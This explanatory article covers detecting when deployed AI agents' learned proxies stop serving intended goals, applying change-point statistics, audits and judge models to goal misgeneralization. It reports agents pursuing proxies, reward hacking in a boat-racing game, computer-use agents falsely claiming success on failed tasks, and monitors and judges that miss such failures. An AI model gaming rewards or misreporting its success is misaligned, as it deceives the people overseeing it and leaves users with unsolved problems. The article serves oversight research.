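# Detecting When a Deployed AI Agent's Learned Proxies Stop Tracking Its Intended Goals

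## How a learned proxy separates from the intended goal

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a company's help desk, to achieve a goal its designers intend. Most agents learn their behaviour through training, where they can mistakenly learn to pursue a proxy, which is something that was only correlated with the intended goal in the training situations. While the proxy and the goal remain correlated, the results look right. When the environment changes, the two can separate, and the agent may keep pursuing the proxy as skilfully as before. The proxy break is the point in deployment at which pursuing the proxy stops serving the intended goal.

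Sequential change-point detection is an older, separate field in which statisticians monitor a stream of data and raise an alarm soon after the process behind the data changes. It seems suited to detecting proxy breaks, since a proxy break is a change at an unknown time that designers would want to hear about quickly. How well it works for this depends mostly on which data the designers can collect, because a skilful agent with the wrong goal produces many of the same numbers as one with the right goal.

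### CoinRun and other early examples

When a learned proxy separates from the intended goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for good outcomes. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimizing a different reward from the one it was trained on.

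Their best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end.

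"Go right" and "go to the wall" both explain this behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which favours "go right". Telling the two apart took a purpose-built experiment even in a toy game, so the designers of a real agent should not expect to know in advance which proxy it has learned.

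In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same failure without reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples in which the model asks the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an arithmetic expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which is consistent with all ten examples.

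In another of their examples, which matters more for monitoring, an agent in a small grid world collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The agent's own success caused this shift in conditions partway through a run, without anyone altering the environment.

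These results are now old, and they only partly convinced people at the time. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, described the known examples as sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. Shah and colleagues had conceded that they designed many of their examples to produce failures.

Later experiments are cleaner, though most are still contrived. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of CoinRun. They trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and scored 26%, roughly chance, compared with 67% when it was trained on shuffled options. On 29% of the test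 questions, its written reasoning reached the right number but it still picked the wrong option. Some larger models in the same family resisted the shortcut, so a confounded reward does not always cause this failure. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists "Proxy Goal Convergence" among seven failure modes seen in production systems.

### Why training does not reveal the proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define two kinds of training situation. In a "non-distinguishing" situation, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In their example, a mouse is in a maze with cheese in the corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves. Such a situation never provides a training signal against the proxy, however often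 the agent meets it. In a "distinguishing" situation, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than an amount *C*.

Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share *p* of training situations are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in distinguishing situations and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most *p*. Real training stops near the best policy, say within ε of it, so if *p* is no larger than ε, training can end on the proxy-pursuing policy. If the distinguishing share rises to *q* in deployment, the same policy can lose more than *qC* on average. With *p* = 0.01, ε = 0.02, *q* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, an average loss of at most 0.01 in training can become more than 0.45 in deployment.

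This shows only that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Which goal the agent learns depends on what its architecture and training method make easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

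Results in practice can be better than the theorem suggests. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But designers have to guess which features to vary, and every training set holds many features fixed. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in training. The assistant learns to book restaurants, although the intended goal is to arrange meetings where the user prefers.

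An agent outside its training range can still behave consistently, so erratic behaviour may not be there to draw attention to the problem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The preferences were orderly even though training had done nothing to make them so. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, so an agent's proxy may date from a stage that its designers consider finished.

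### Lost competence and badly written rewards

An agent can fail by following a learned proxy instead of the intended goal, or by losing the ability to act coherently. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner smoothly despite repeated penalties. Only the second failure meets their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the system still has the capabilities the intended goal needs and that its behaviour fits some other goal.

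Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a reward or following a fixed mechanical routine. It compares how probable the agent's recorded actions are under each explanation. In a small grid world, they put the probability of goal pursuit at 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and at 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

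*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed case that rules out lost ability more directly. The researchers prepared a language model so that its willingness to answer depended on a label in front of the question, then trained it further on questions with label A. On identical questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. For monitoring teams, this means that error messages, time-outs and stalled sessions can reveal a breakdown but can all stay normal when a proxy stops tracking the intended goal.

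Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the reward itself is badly written. Hadshar describes an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a loop where it could collect the most points while circling, crashing and catching fire. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the agent learns something else from it. Langosco and colleagues point out that the boat's score stays high, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on its original training reward. If designers can still compute that reward in deployment, even for a sample of cases, they can monitor it for the drop that should occur when the proxy stops tracking the intended goal.

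### A support agent that closes tickets

An invented example makes this concrete. A company trains an AI agent to answer customer support tickets. The goal is solved problems, and in training human reviewers reward the agent only when a problem really is solved. Closed tickets and solved problems nearly always go together, though, and the agent learns to get tickets closed. (Had the company rewarded closure itself, this would be a badly written reward, and much of the monitoring problem would look the same.)

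In deployment the agent closes 95% of its tickets. Staff audit a random sample of the closed tickets and give each an audit label, a trusted verdict on whether the problem was solved. They find 10% unsolved. Then the company changes its product, and some of the agent's standard fixes now suppress a fault for a day without fixing the cause. The agent could pass these tickets to an engineer, which would keep them open longer, but it continues to send the standard fixes. Customers accept them and the tickets close. Audits now find 30% unsolved, although the closure rate is still 95%.

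The agent still closes 950 of every 1,000 tickets, but it now solves only 665 of those, down from 855. That means 190 more customers have a broken product, while a manager who watches only the closure rate sees no change. The proxy was never perfect, since 10% of closed tickets were already unsolved. An alarm triggered by every unsolved ticket would have been going off since the first day, so the monitor has to detect that the rate has risen from 10% to 30%.

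Shah and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical in which a future coding system has learned to get people to click "merge" on its work. For a while, writing useful code is the best way to do that.

### Raising an alarm on a stream of data

Sequential detection works on a monitored stream, a sequence of numbers that arrive one at a time. Here each audited ticket supplies a 1 if the problem is unsolved and a 0 if it is solved. Before some unknown time, the change point, the numbers follow the pre-change distribution, in which the probability of a 1 is 0.1. From then on they follow the post-change distribution, in which it is 0.3. After each number, the detector either raises an alarm or waits for the next one, using only the numbers that have arrived so far. Statisticians call an alarm time chosen under this restriction a stopping time.

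A detection rule can raise a false alarm before the change point or respond late after it. The usual measure of how well a rule avoids false alarms is its average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations until a false alarm when nothing ever changes. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm.

A crude rule illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay. Suppose staff audit tickets in batches of ten and raise an alarm whenever a batch contains three or more unsolved tickets. If nothing has changed, about 7% of batches trigger the alarm by chance, which gives an ARL of about 142 tickets. After the change, 62% of batches trigger it, so the alarm comes after roughly 16 tickets. Raising the threshold to five unsolved tickets lengthens the ARL to about 6,100 tickets but increases the delay to about 67.

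*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a tutorial by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), shows the same tension between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms, using a change too small to see by eye. In its simulated stream of random noise, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. On that one run, a detector with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

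Change detection developed in factory inspection. Older control charts, like the batch rule above, judged each sample without using the evidence from earlier ones. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule, now known as CUSUM, that adds up the evidence across samples. He also introduced the average run length as a way to evaluate such rules.

### How little work joins the two subjects

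Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring deployed models for goal misgeneralization, but they discussed the idea in only one sentence before turning to prevention. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) addresses detection indirectly, by letting a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a short position piece, is the closest work from statistics on this problem. It argues that operators should score each interaction with a deployed language model, for example on reliability or refusals, and run change-point alarms on the scores. It does not discuss learned proxies.

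Two papers from August 2026 run CUSUM alarms on language-model agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitors only to healthy runs and tests them on four kinds of injected failure. *CURA* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Of 71 failed tasks, 64 ended with the agent claiming success and none with the agent declaring failure, which is a good reason to use an outside monitor. The monitors in both papers are designed to detect failing tasks, whatever the cause, so the results bear only indirectly on detecting when a proxy stops tracking the intended goal.

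The closest experiment is by Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, although it concerns programs that AI agents write, not proxies that they learn. The researchers changed the environment so that a program's actions remained valid but its task failed. Checks that the agents wrote into their programs missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains. An outside monitor, which learned the normal range of each program's records from 20 ordinary runs, missed 0% to 18% of the failures in three of those domains. In the same three domains, it also raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still did its job. A learned proxy can likewise undergo a benign shift, a change in the environment or the agent that leaves the proxy serving the intended goal. Such a shift can set off a change detector just as a proxy break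 can.

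## Whether the break can be detected at all

A change detector responds to a change in the distribution of its stream. Whether the agent still serves the intended goal is a separate matter, and either can change without the other. The support agent supplies an example of each combination:

| | Proxy still serves the goal | Proxy broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stream unchanged** | Closure rate in an ordinary week: no alarm, and nothing is wrong | Closure rate after the product change: no alarm, while unsolved tickets triple |
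| **Stream changed** | Language of the messages after the company opens in a new country: an alarm, and nothing is wrong | Audit labels after the product change: an alarm, and a real problem |

Alarms are common even when nothing is wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a shift in the data was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. The distribution really did change, so these are not false alarms in the statistical sense, and a long average run length (ARL) between false alarms does not prevent them. Collecting more data can produce more of these alarms because it makes small, harmless changes easier to detect.

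A broken proxy behind an unchanged stream is the harder problem, because no choice of detector can fix it.

### A stream with no evidence in it

The evidence in one observation is the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average of that number once the change has happened. If P is the pre-change distribution and Q the post-change distribution, it is

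D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x and the result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

In the audit labels, each unsolved ticket adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10 nats, of evidence for a change, and each solved ticket subtracts 0.25 nats. After the product change, 30% of audited tickets are unsolved, so the average gain is about 0.154 nats per ticket. Closures provide no evidence, however many tickets are counted, because a closed ticket adds ln(0.95/0.95) and an open one adds ln(0.05/0.05), which are both zero.

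If the break doesn't change the probability that a ticket closes, and tickets close independently, no rule that uses only closures can detect it better than chance. Any sequence of closures is exactly as probable with the break as without it, so a rule's alarm times have the same distribution in both cases. Suppose a rule's average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is 10,000 tickets and the proxy is broken from the first ticket. The average detection delay is then also 10,000 tickets. Lowering the threshold until the average delay is 100 tickets produces a false alarm every 100 tickets on average.

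The argument applies to the closure record, not to the break itself. If the suppressed fault returns after a day and customers write in again, the number of repeat tickets rises, and a detector monitoring that number could detect the break. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) describes the same situation with several data channels, only one of which changes. An observer watching another channel receives data from the pre-change distribution indefinitely.

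Solozobov tested a version of this on 1.37 million loans from an eleven-year credit dataset. Four monitors tracked the applicants' features and the scoring model's outputs, but not repayment. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and repayment, no monitor's reading changed at all in any time window. This result was guaranteed, because the change did not affect anything the monitors tracked. When the features themselves changed, one monitor's index rose by as much as 1.84, well above a common industry alarm level of 0.2. Repayment data would have shown the hidden change, but in consumer credit it takes 12 to 36 months to arrive.

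### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write *x* for a ticket, *a* for what the agent does with it and *y* for whether the problem gets solved. The probability of all three together factors into

P(x, a, y) = P(x) · π(a | x) · P(y | x, a),

where π is the agent's policy. Covariate shift is a change in the first factor alone: different tickets arrive, but the same action on the same ticket works as often as before. Concept shift is a change in the last factor, the relation between action and outcome. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use the simpler version without an action, P(x) · P(y | x), and conclude that without outcome labels one can detect only changes that move the inputs.

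The middle factor stays fixed unless someone retrains the agent, but it can change by itself if training continues. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this case with proxies that designers write down as rewards. In its traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Training the cars to maximise speed destroys that correlation and leaves commutes worse than at the start, even though the roads are the same. The cars also behave differently, so a monitor on their actions would have a change to detect.

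Either kind of shift can break a learned proxy. The change in CoinRun is a covariate shift, because the researchers moved the coin but touching it was still worth 10 points. The coin's position is visible on the screen, so a monitor on the inputs could detect the change, but not whether it matters. The product change in the ticket example is a concept shift, because the same complaint gets the same fix but the fix works less often. A monitor can detect this only from outcomes, unless the fault also leads customers to describe new symptoms.

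*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three kinds of shift with simulated data and a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from their age. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the input shift is harmless, because the training data covered young adults well and their risk is easy to predict. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, the input shift is harmful. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the patients' ages stay the same but the risk changes. In the simulation, a monitor that used only ages did not react to the new microbe, while one that also used diagnoses raised an alarm. Comparing the two monitors is one way to distinguish kinds of shift.

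Statistics on the inputs can't replace data on the outcomes, because the agent's success rate can change even when the inputs don't. Suppose 80% of closed tickets are password problems, of which the agent solves 95%, and the other 20% are device faults, of which it solves 70%. Overall it solves 90%. Then the mix shifts to 40% password problems and 60% device faults. If the agent still solves each kind as often as before, the overall rate falls to 80%. If its rate on device faults also drops to 40%, the overall rate for the same incoming tickets is 62%.

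Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general version for classifiers. Labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and outcomes. The assumption of pure covariate shift meets this condition, provided that the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. So does the assumption of label shift, in which the outcomes become more or less frequent but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same. The two assumptions can give different accuracies from the same data, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right. Garg and colleagues also built an estimator from the model's own confidence that was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on standard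 benchmarks, though their theorem guarantees that it fails on some shifts.

Covariate and concept shift are hard to tell apart when deployment brings inputs unlike any in training. Measuring concept shift means comparing the old relation with the new one at the same input. If every training level had its coin at the wall, there is no old relation for a coin in the middle. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value. Their replacement compares each new input mostly with nearby old ones, and designers can estimate it from labelled samples. A monitor can still flag the unfamiliar input, but it has no record of what normally follows such an input.

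### How long before the proxy and the goal disagree

Covariate and concept shift are defined by changes in the data, without reference to the agent's goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a shift in terms of the proxy. They call a situation distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce performance on the intended goal by more than *C*. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of these situations rises from *p* in training to *q* in deployment. The worrying case is when *p* is near 0 and *q* is near 1.

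A particular agent may actually go wrong in a smaller share of situations than *q*, because it may happen to choose actions that serve both the proxy and the goal.

The value of *p* does not have to be tiny, either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds with ordinary methods and varied *p*. The agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. On distinguishing levels, these agents still earned high proxy reward while missing the intended goal, so a monitor on proxy reward would have recorded nothing unusual.

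Situations that distinguish the proxy from the goal may also still be rare when a shift begins. If each ticket presents one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* tickets is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the average wait for the first is 1/*q* tickets. With *q* = 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 tickets, and it takes 2,995 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If staff audit a random 5% of tickets, the average wait until an audit includes a distinguishing ticket is 20,000 tickets, and a 95% chance takes about 60,000. Until then, the audit labels contain no evidence of the disagreement, so no alarm rule applied to them can shorten the wait.

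Even then, one failure proves little if failures also happened before. Rare events carry little evidence per observation, even when their rate changes a lot. Suppose the failure rate among audited tickets rises from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold increase yields only about 0.014 nats per audited ticket, less than a tenth of the 0.154 nats from the threefold increase in the original ticket example.

### The condition for detectability

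These calculations assume that both distributions are known, but designers usually know neither. A more realistic task is to accept any unsolved rate up to 10% as normal and raise an alarm for anything higher. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) proves exactly when this kind of detection is possible.

Designers need a list of tests, each using a fixed number of observations. For every distribution they want to catch, at least one test must give a positive result more often than it would under any distribution they accept as normal. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A workable detector exists if and only if such a list exists.

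Formally, let 𝒫 be the class of normal distributions and 𝒬 the class of broken ones. Test number *m* gives a positive result when a block of *n*ₘ observations falls in a set *B*ₘ. The condition is that for every Q in 𝒬 there is some *m* with

Q(Bₘ) > sup P(Bₘ), taken over all P in 𝒫,

where each probability is for *n*ₘ independent draws and "sup" means the least upper bound. "Workable" also has an exact meaning. For each target γ, the ARL must be at least γ, and the chance of a false alarm within the first *n* observations must be at most *n*/γ, whichever normal distribution holds. The expected delay, in the worst case over the normal distribution, the change point and the earlier data, must become a vanishing fraction of γ as γ grows. When the condition holds, Ramdas gets a delay that grows only with the logarithm of γ.

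The proof has two directions. A test with an edge is a bet that gains on average after the change but never before it. Repeating the bet on fresh data after the change makes the winnings grow exponentially, and a bettor who doesn't know which test to use can divide the stake over the whole list (detectors built from such bets are called e-detectors). Conversely, a detector that works can be turned into a test with an edge by scoring how early it raises its alarm, from nearly 1 for an immediate alarm down to 0 for none before γ. The limit on false alarms keeps the average score below one half under every normal distribution. If the expected delay for a broken distribution is under γ/2, the average score there is above one half.

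For audited tickets, it is enough to test whether each ticket is unsolved. At most 10% are unsolved under normal conditions, compared with 30% after the product change. The test can also detect a rise to 12%, but each ticket then provides only 0.0021 nats of evidence, about 73 times less than at 30%. Every fixed rate above 10% is detectable in Ramdas's sense, but no single bound on the delay covers them all, because the rate can be arbitrarily close to 10%. A team that wants a guaranteed delay has to choose the smallest rise it wants to detect.

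Some changes can be detected only by examining two or more observations together. Suppose a reading stays constant, at any value, when the system is normal and varies when it is broken. A single reading is consistent with both states, but two different readings show that the system is broken.

### When the broken behaviour already counts as normal

Suppose the ticket agent's reference period included a fortnight in which 30% of audited tickets were unsolved, and the team accepts any rate up to 30% as normal. The distribution after the product change then belongs to 𝒫, the set of distributions that count as normal. Any test's probability of raising an alarm under that distribution therefore cannot exceed its highest probability of doing so under the normal ones, and the condition for detection fails.

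If the normal class includes every rate below 30%, a break that moves the rate to exactly 30% is still undetectable. Ramdas shows that for data with countably many possible values, such as solved and unsolved, a broken distribution is undetectable exactly when it belongs to the normal class or is a limit of distributions in it. A rate of 30% is the limit of 29%, 29.9%, 29.99% and so on, which are all in the normal class.

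When no test can do better than chance, the limit on false alarms applies to the broken distribution too, and the expected delay is at least γ/2, or 5,000 audited tickets when γ = 10,000. With the normal limit at 10%, Ramdas's formula for the best delay at large γ, ln γ divided by the evidence per observation, gives a delay of about 60 tickets. Teams that get tired of alarms from benign shifts will want to widen what counts as normal, and each widening risks including the broken behaviour.

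Ramdas's limit on early false alarms is stricter than an ARL requirement, and the theorem depends on it. In one constructed example, no test does better than chance, yet a rule achieves an ARL of at least γ with an expected delay of at most two observations. Few teams would want to use this rule, because under most of the normal distributions it raises a false alarm on the first observation nearly half the time and reaches the required average only through rare, extremely long runs.

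The theorem also assumes that observations are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. Data from agents often violate these assumptions. One faulty release produces a cluster of related tickets, and in the shield-gathering game the agent's own success changed the conditions it met later. Auditing tickets at random weakens the dependence between neighbouring labels but doesn't remove weekly cycles. Ramdas lists dependent observations as an open problem. The argument about the closure rate still holds without independence if the whole sequence of closures, including its order and timing, has the same joint distribution with or without the break. An equal closure rate alone doesn't guarantee that.

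## Choosing what to monitor: behaviour, audited outcomes and internal activity

The closure rate is a poor stream to monitor because it doesn't change when the proxy breaks. Designers need a stream that does. The best candidates, audits and later outcomes, are close to the intended goal but tend to take time and staff. Action counts, confidence scores and internal activity are available immediately and take almost no effort to collect, but they mostly describe the agent, which may behave exactly as it did before its proxy broke.

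### Rewards, audits and later outcomes

Designers should start by monitoring the training reward if it is well written and they can still compute it in deployment. In CoinRun, the average reward falls as soon as the agent starts missing coins. Few real tasks have a reward that is this easy to compute. The support agent's training reward came from human reviewers, so computing it in deployment means paying them to keep reviewing, which is effectively an audit. A badly written reward doesn't help, because it can stay high while the agent fails at the intended goal, as in the boat race.

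Suppose the company closes 1,000 tickets a day and staff audit a random 5% of them, at ten minutes each. The 50 daily audits take about eight hours, which is full-time work for one reviewer. Ramdas's formula gives a delay of about 60 audited tickets, or 1.2 days at this rate. In that time the agent leaves roughly 240 more customers with a broken product than it would have before.

Audits also have to distinguish lasting fixes from temporary ones. The agent's standard fixes now suppress the fault for a day, so a reviewer who tests the product an hour after the ticket closes will find it working. The reviewer has to test it after the fix wears off, or an engineer has to check the cause. The audited tickets also need to be chosen at random. If staff audit only the tickets that draw complaints, the measured share of unsolved tickets will depend partly on which customers complain.

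Later outcomes cover more cases with less work. Suppose 60% of customers with an unsolved problem write in again within a week, compared with 5% of the others. The share of closed tickets that lead to a repeat ticket would rise from 10.5% to 21.5% after the product change. The increase is clear, but the first complete figures arrive a week late. A team that looks earlier has to compare tickets of the same age, because a customer whose ticket was closed this morning has had little time to write again. This measure also misses customers who give up and never write again.

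Users' reactions during a conversation arrive sooner. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's sentiment deteriorated, then assess whether ChatGPT did something misaligned that might have caused it. The company does not treat sentiment as a target, which seems right because sentiment can also fail to reveal that a proxy has stopped tracking the intended goal. The customers in the ticket example accepted the standard fix and were probably satisfied when the conversation ended.

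### Action statistics and disagreement with a trusted policy

Action statistics include tool calls per session, message length and the share of tickets the agent passes to an engineer. They can reveal a break when new conditions lead the agent to do something new, as when the maze agent went out of its way to collect useless keys. They do not detect the product change, because the agent sends the same fixes as before. Coherence and stability scores can also miss a break, because they can stay high while accuracy collapses.

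A count of actions doesn't show what the agent should have done. One way to judge the actions is to compare the agent with a trusted policy, usually an older or simpler agent whose behaviour people have checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built an early benchmark for this, Polynomaly. They trained agents of different sizes on deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic and pandemic policy. In one simulation, the aim was short commutes but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the more numerous highway cars could go faster, but it left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

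The switch came suddenly at a certain network size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a detector could tell when true reward starts to fall, without flagging harmless policies. One author labelled 74 policies by their true reward, 36 as acceptable and 38 as problematic, leaving out ambiguous ones.

The detectors worked in four steps:

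1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic or 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities it gives to each action, and the probabilities the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
3. Measure the distance between the two distributions, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the distributions are identical.
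4. Combine the distances into one score, either by averaging them or by taking their range.

The results below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Simulation and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
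| Merge: terms wrongly weighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge: speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: terms wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. In the pandemic simulation, the range worked much better than the average. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, so the two may have differed sharply at a few moments and little otherwise, which an average would hide. The samples are small, though. The pandemic task has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so reversing a single pair changes the AUROC by 2.4 points.

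Polynomaly also had each detector score a finished policy, so its results include no change point, detection delay or average run length. Its agents learned from faulty rewards, whereas goal misgeneralization happens under correct ones.

A more basic limit of disagreement is that it can miss a change in the world that makes both policies wrong. If the company keeps last year's support agent as its trusted policy, both agents will recommend the same standard fixes after the product change, so the monitor will detect no disagreement even though the fixes are wrong. Disagreement is more useful when an update changes the agent, or when the agent meets situations where the trusted policy still serves the intended goal.

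### Scores from a judge model

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another agent's work. It can grade every session within minutes, and its verdicts are useful to a change detector despite its errors. Suppose a judge flags 80% of unsolved tickets and wrongly flags 5% of solved ones. It flags 12.5% of all tickets before the product change and 27.5% afterwards. Each verdict provides about half as much evidence of a change as an audit label, but there are twenty times as many verdicts.

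The table compares the judge with audits and repeat tickets, again using Ramdas's formula. The comparison allows each stream one false alarm every 200 days on average and assumes tickets are independent.

| Stream | Rate before | Rate after | Nats per observation | Observations per day | Time to detect | Extra wait for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit labels | 10% | 30% | 0.154 | 50 | 1.2 days | A day or more |
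| Judge verdicts | 12.5% | 27.5% | 0.080 | 1,000 | About 4 hours | Minutes |
| Repeat tickets within a week | 10.5% | 21.5% | 0.051 | 1,000 | About 6 hours | 7 days |

The calculation that favours the judge assumes that it catches the new failures as often as the old ones. But the transcripts of the new failures show a standard fix that the customer accepted. If the judge flags these tickets only 5% of the time, the same rate as for solved tickets, its overall flag rate stays at 12.5% and provides no evidence of the new failures.

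The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that any evaluator that reduces complex human aims to a score will give the same score to some very different behaviours, such as producing a valid proof and fabricating one. Training a model with an AI judge also passes the judge's blind spots on to the model. The survey is mainly about training, where the model can learn to exploit those blind spots. A deployed agent that no longer learns can't adapt to its judge, but it may already have learned to produce work that looks good.

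The judge's error rates can also change when the agent's performance doesn't. If customers start writing in a different style and the judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 22%, it flags about 27.5% of tickets, the same share it would flag after the product change. Regular audits of a random sample can distinguish the two cases because they show the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates.

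*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges vary. Its benchmark combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking, defined broadly as satisfying an evaluation signal without doing the intended task. Six off-the-shelf models estimated the probability that each of 5,021 examples was a hack. The best model reached an AUROC of 96.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% at the same threshold.

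The judges did worse on the data most like an agent's deployment. On two datasets of long runs with tool use, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. The datasets differ in several ways, so run length may not be the cause. None of the six judges was a frontier model, so stronger models may do better. A support team should still measure its judge's accuracy on its own transcripts.

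A judge's performance also depends on what the transcripts include. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, one judge's AUROC rose from 77.9% to 84.9% and another's fell from 97.7% to 95.0%. A change in what the company logs could therefore shift the judge's scores and be mistaken for a change in the agent. Training a small judge on all but one of the datasets improved its AUROC on the held-out dataset in five of six cases, but lowered it from 86.9% to 72.9% in the sixth, so designers can't count on a judge trained on known failures to recognise a new kind.

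Designers can test a judge by editing the work it grades. They might make the support agent's closing message sound more confident without changing the fix, which should not affect the score. Then they might replace the fix with one that doesn't work, which should lower the score. If the confident tone raises the score and the useless fix doesn't lower it, the judge is grading style. A person has to check that each edit changes only what it is supposed to. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates both kinds of test automatically, including for agent tasks. However, such tests cover only the edits someone thought to make. They would miss a product change that turns a good fix into a bad one, because the transcript stays the same.

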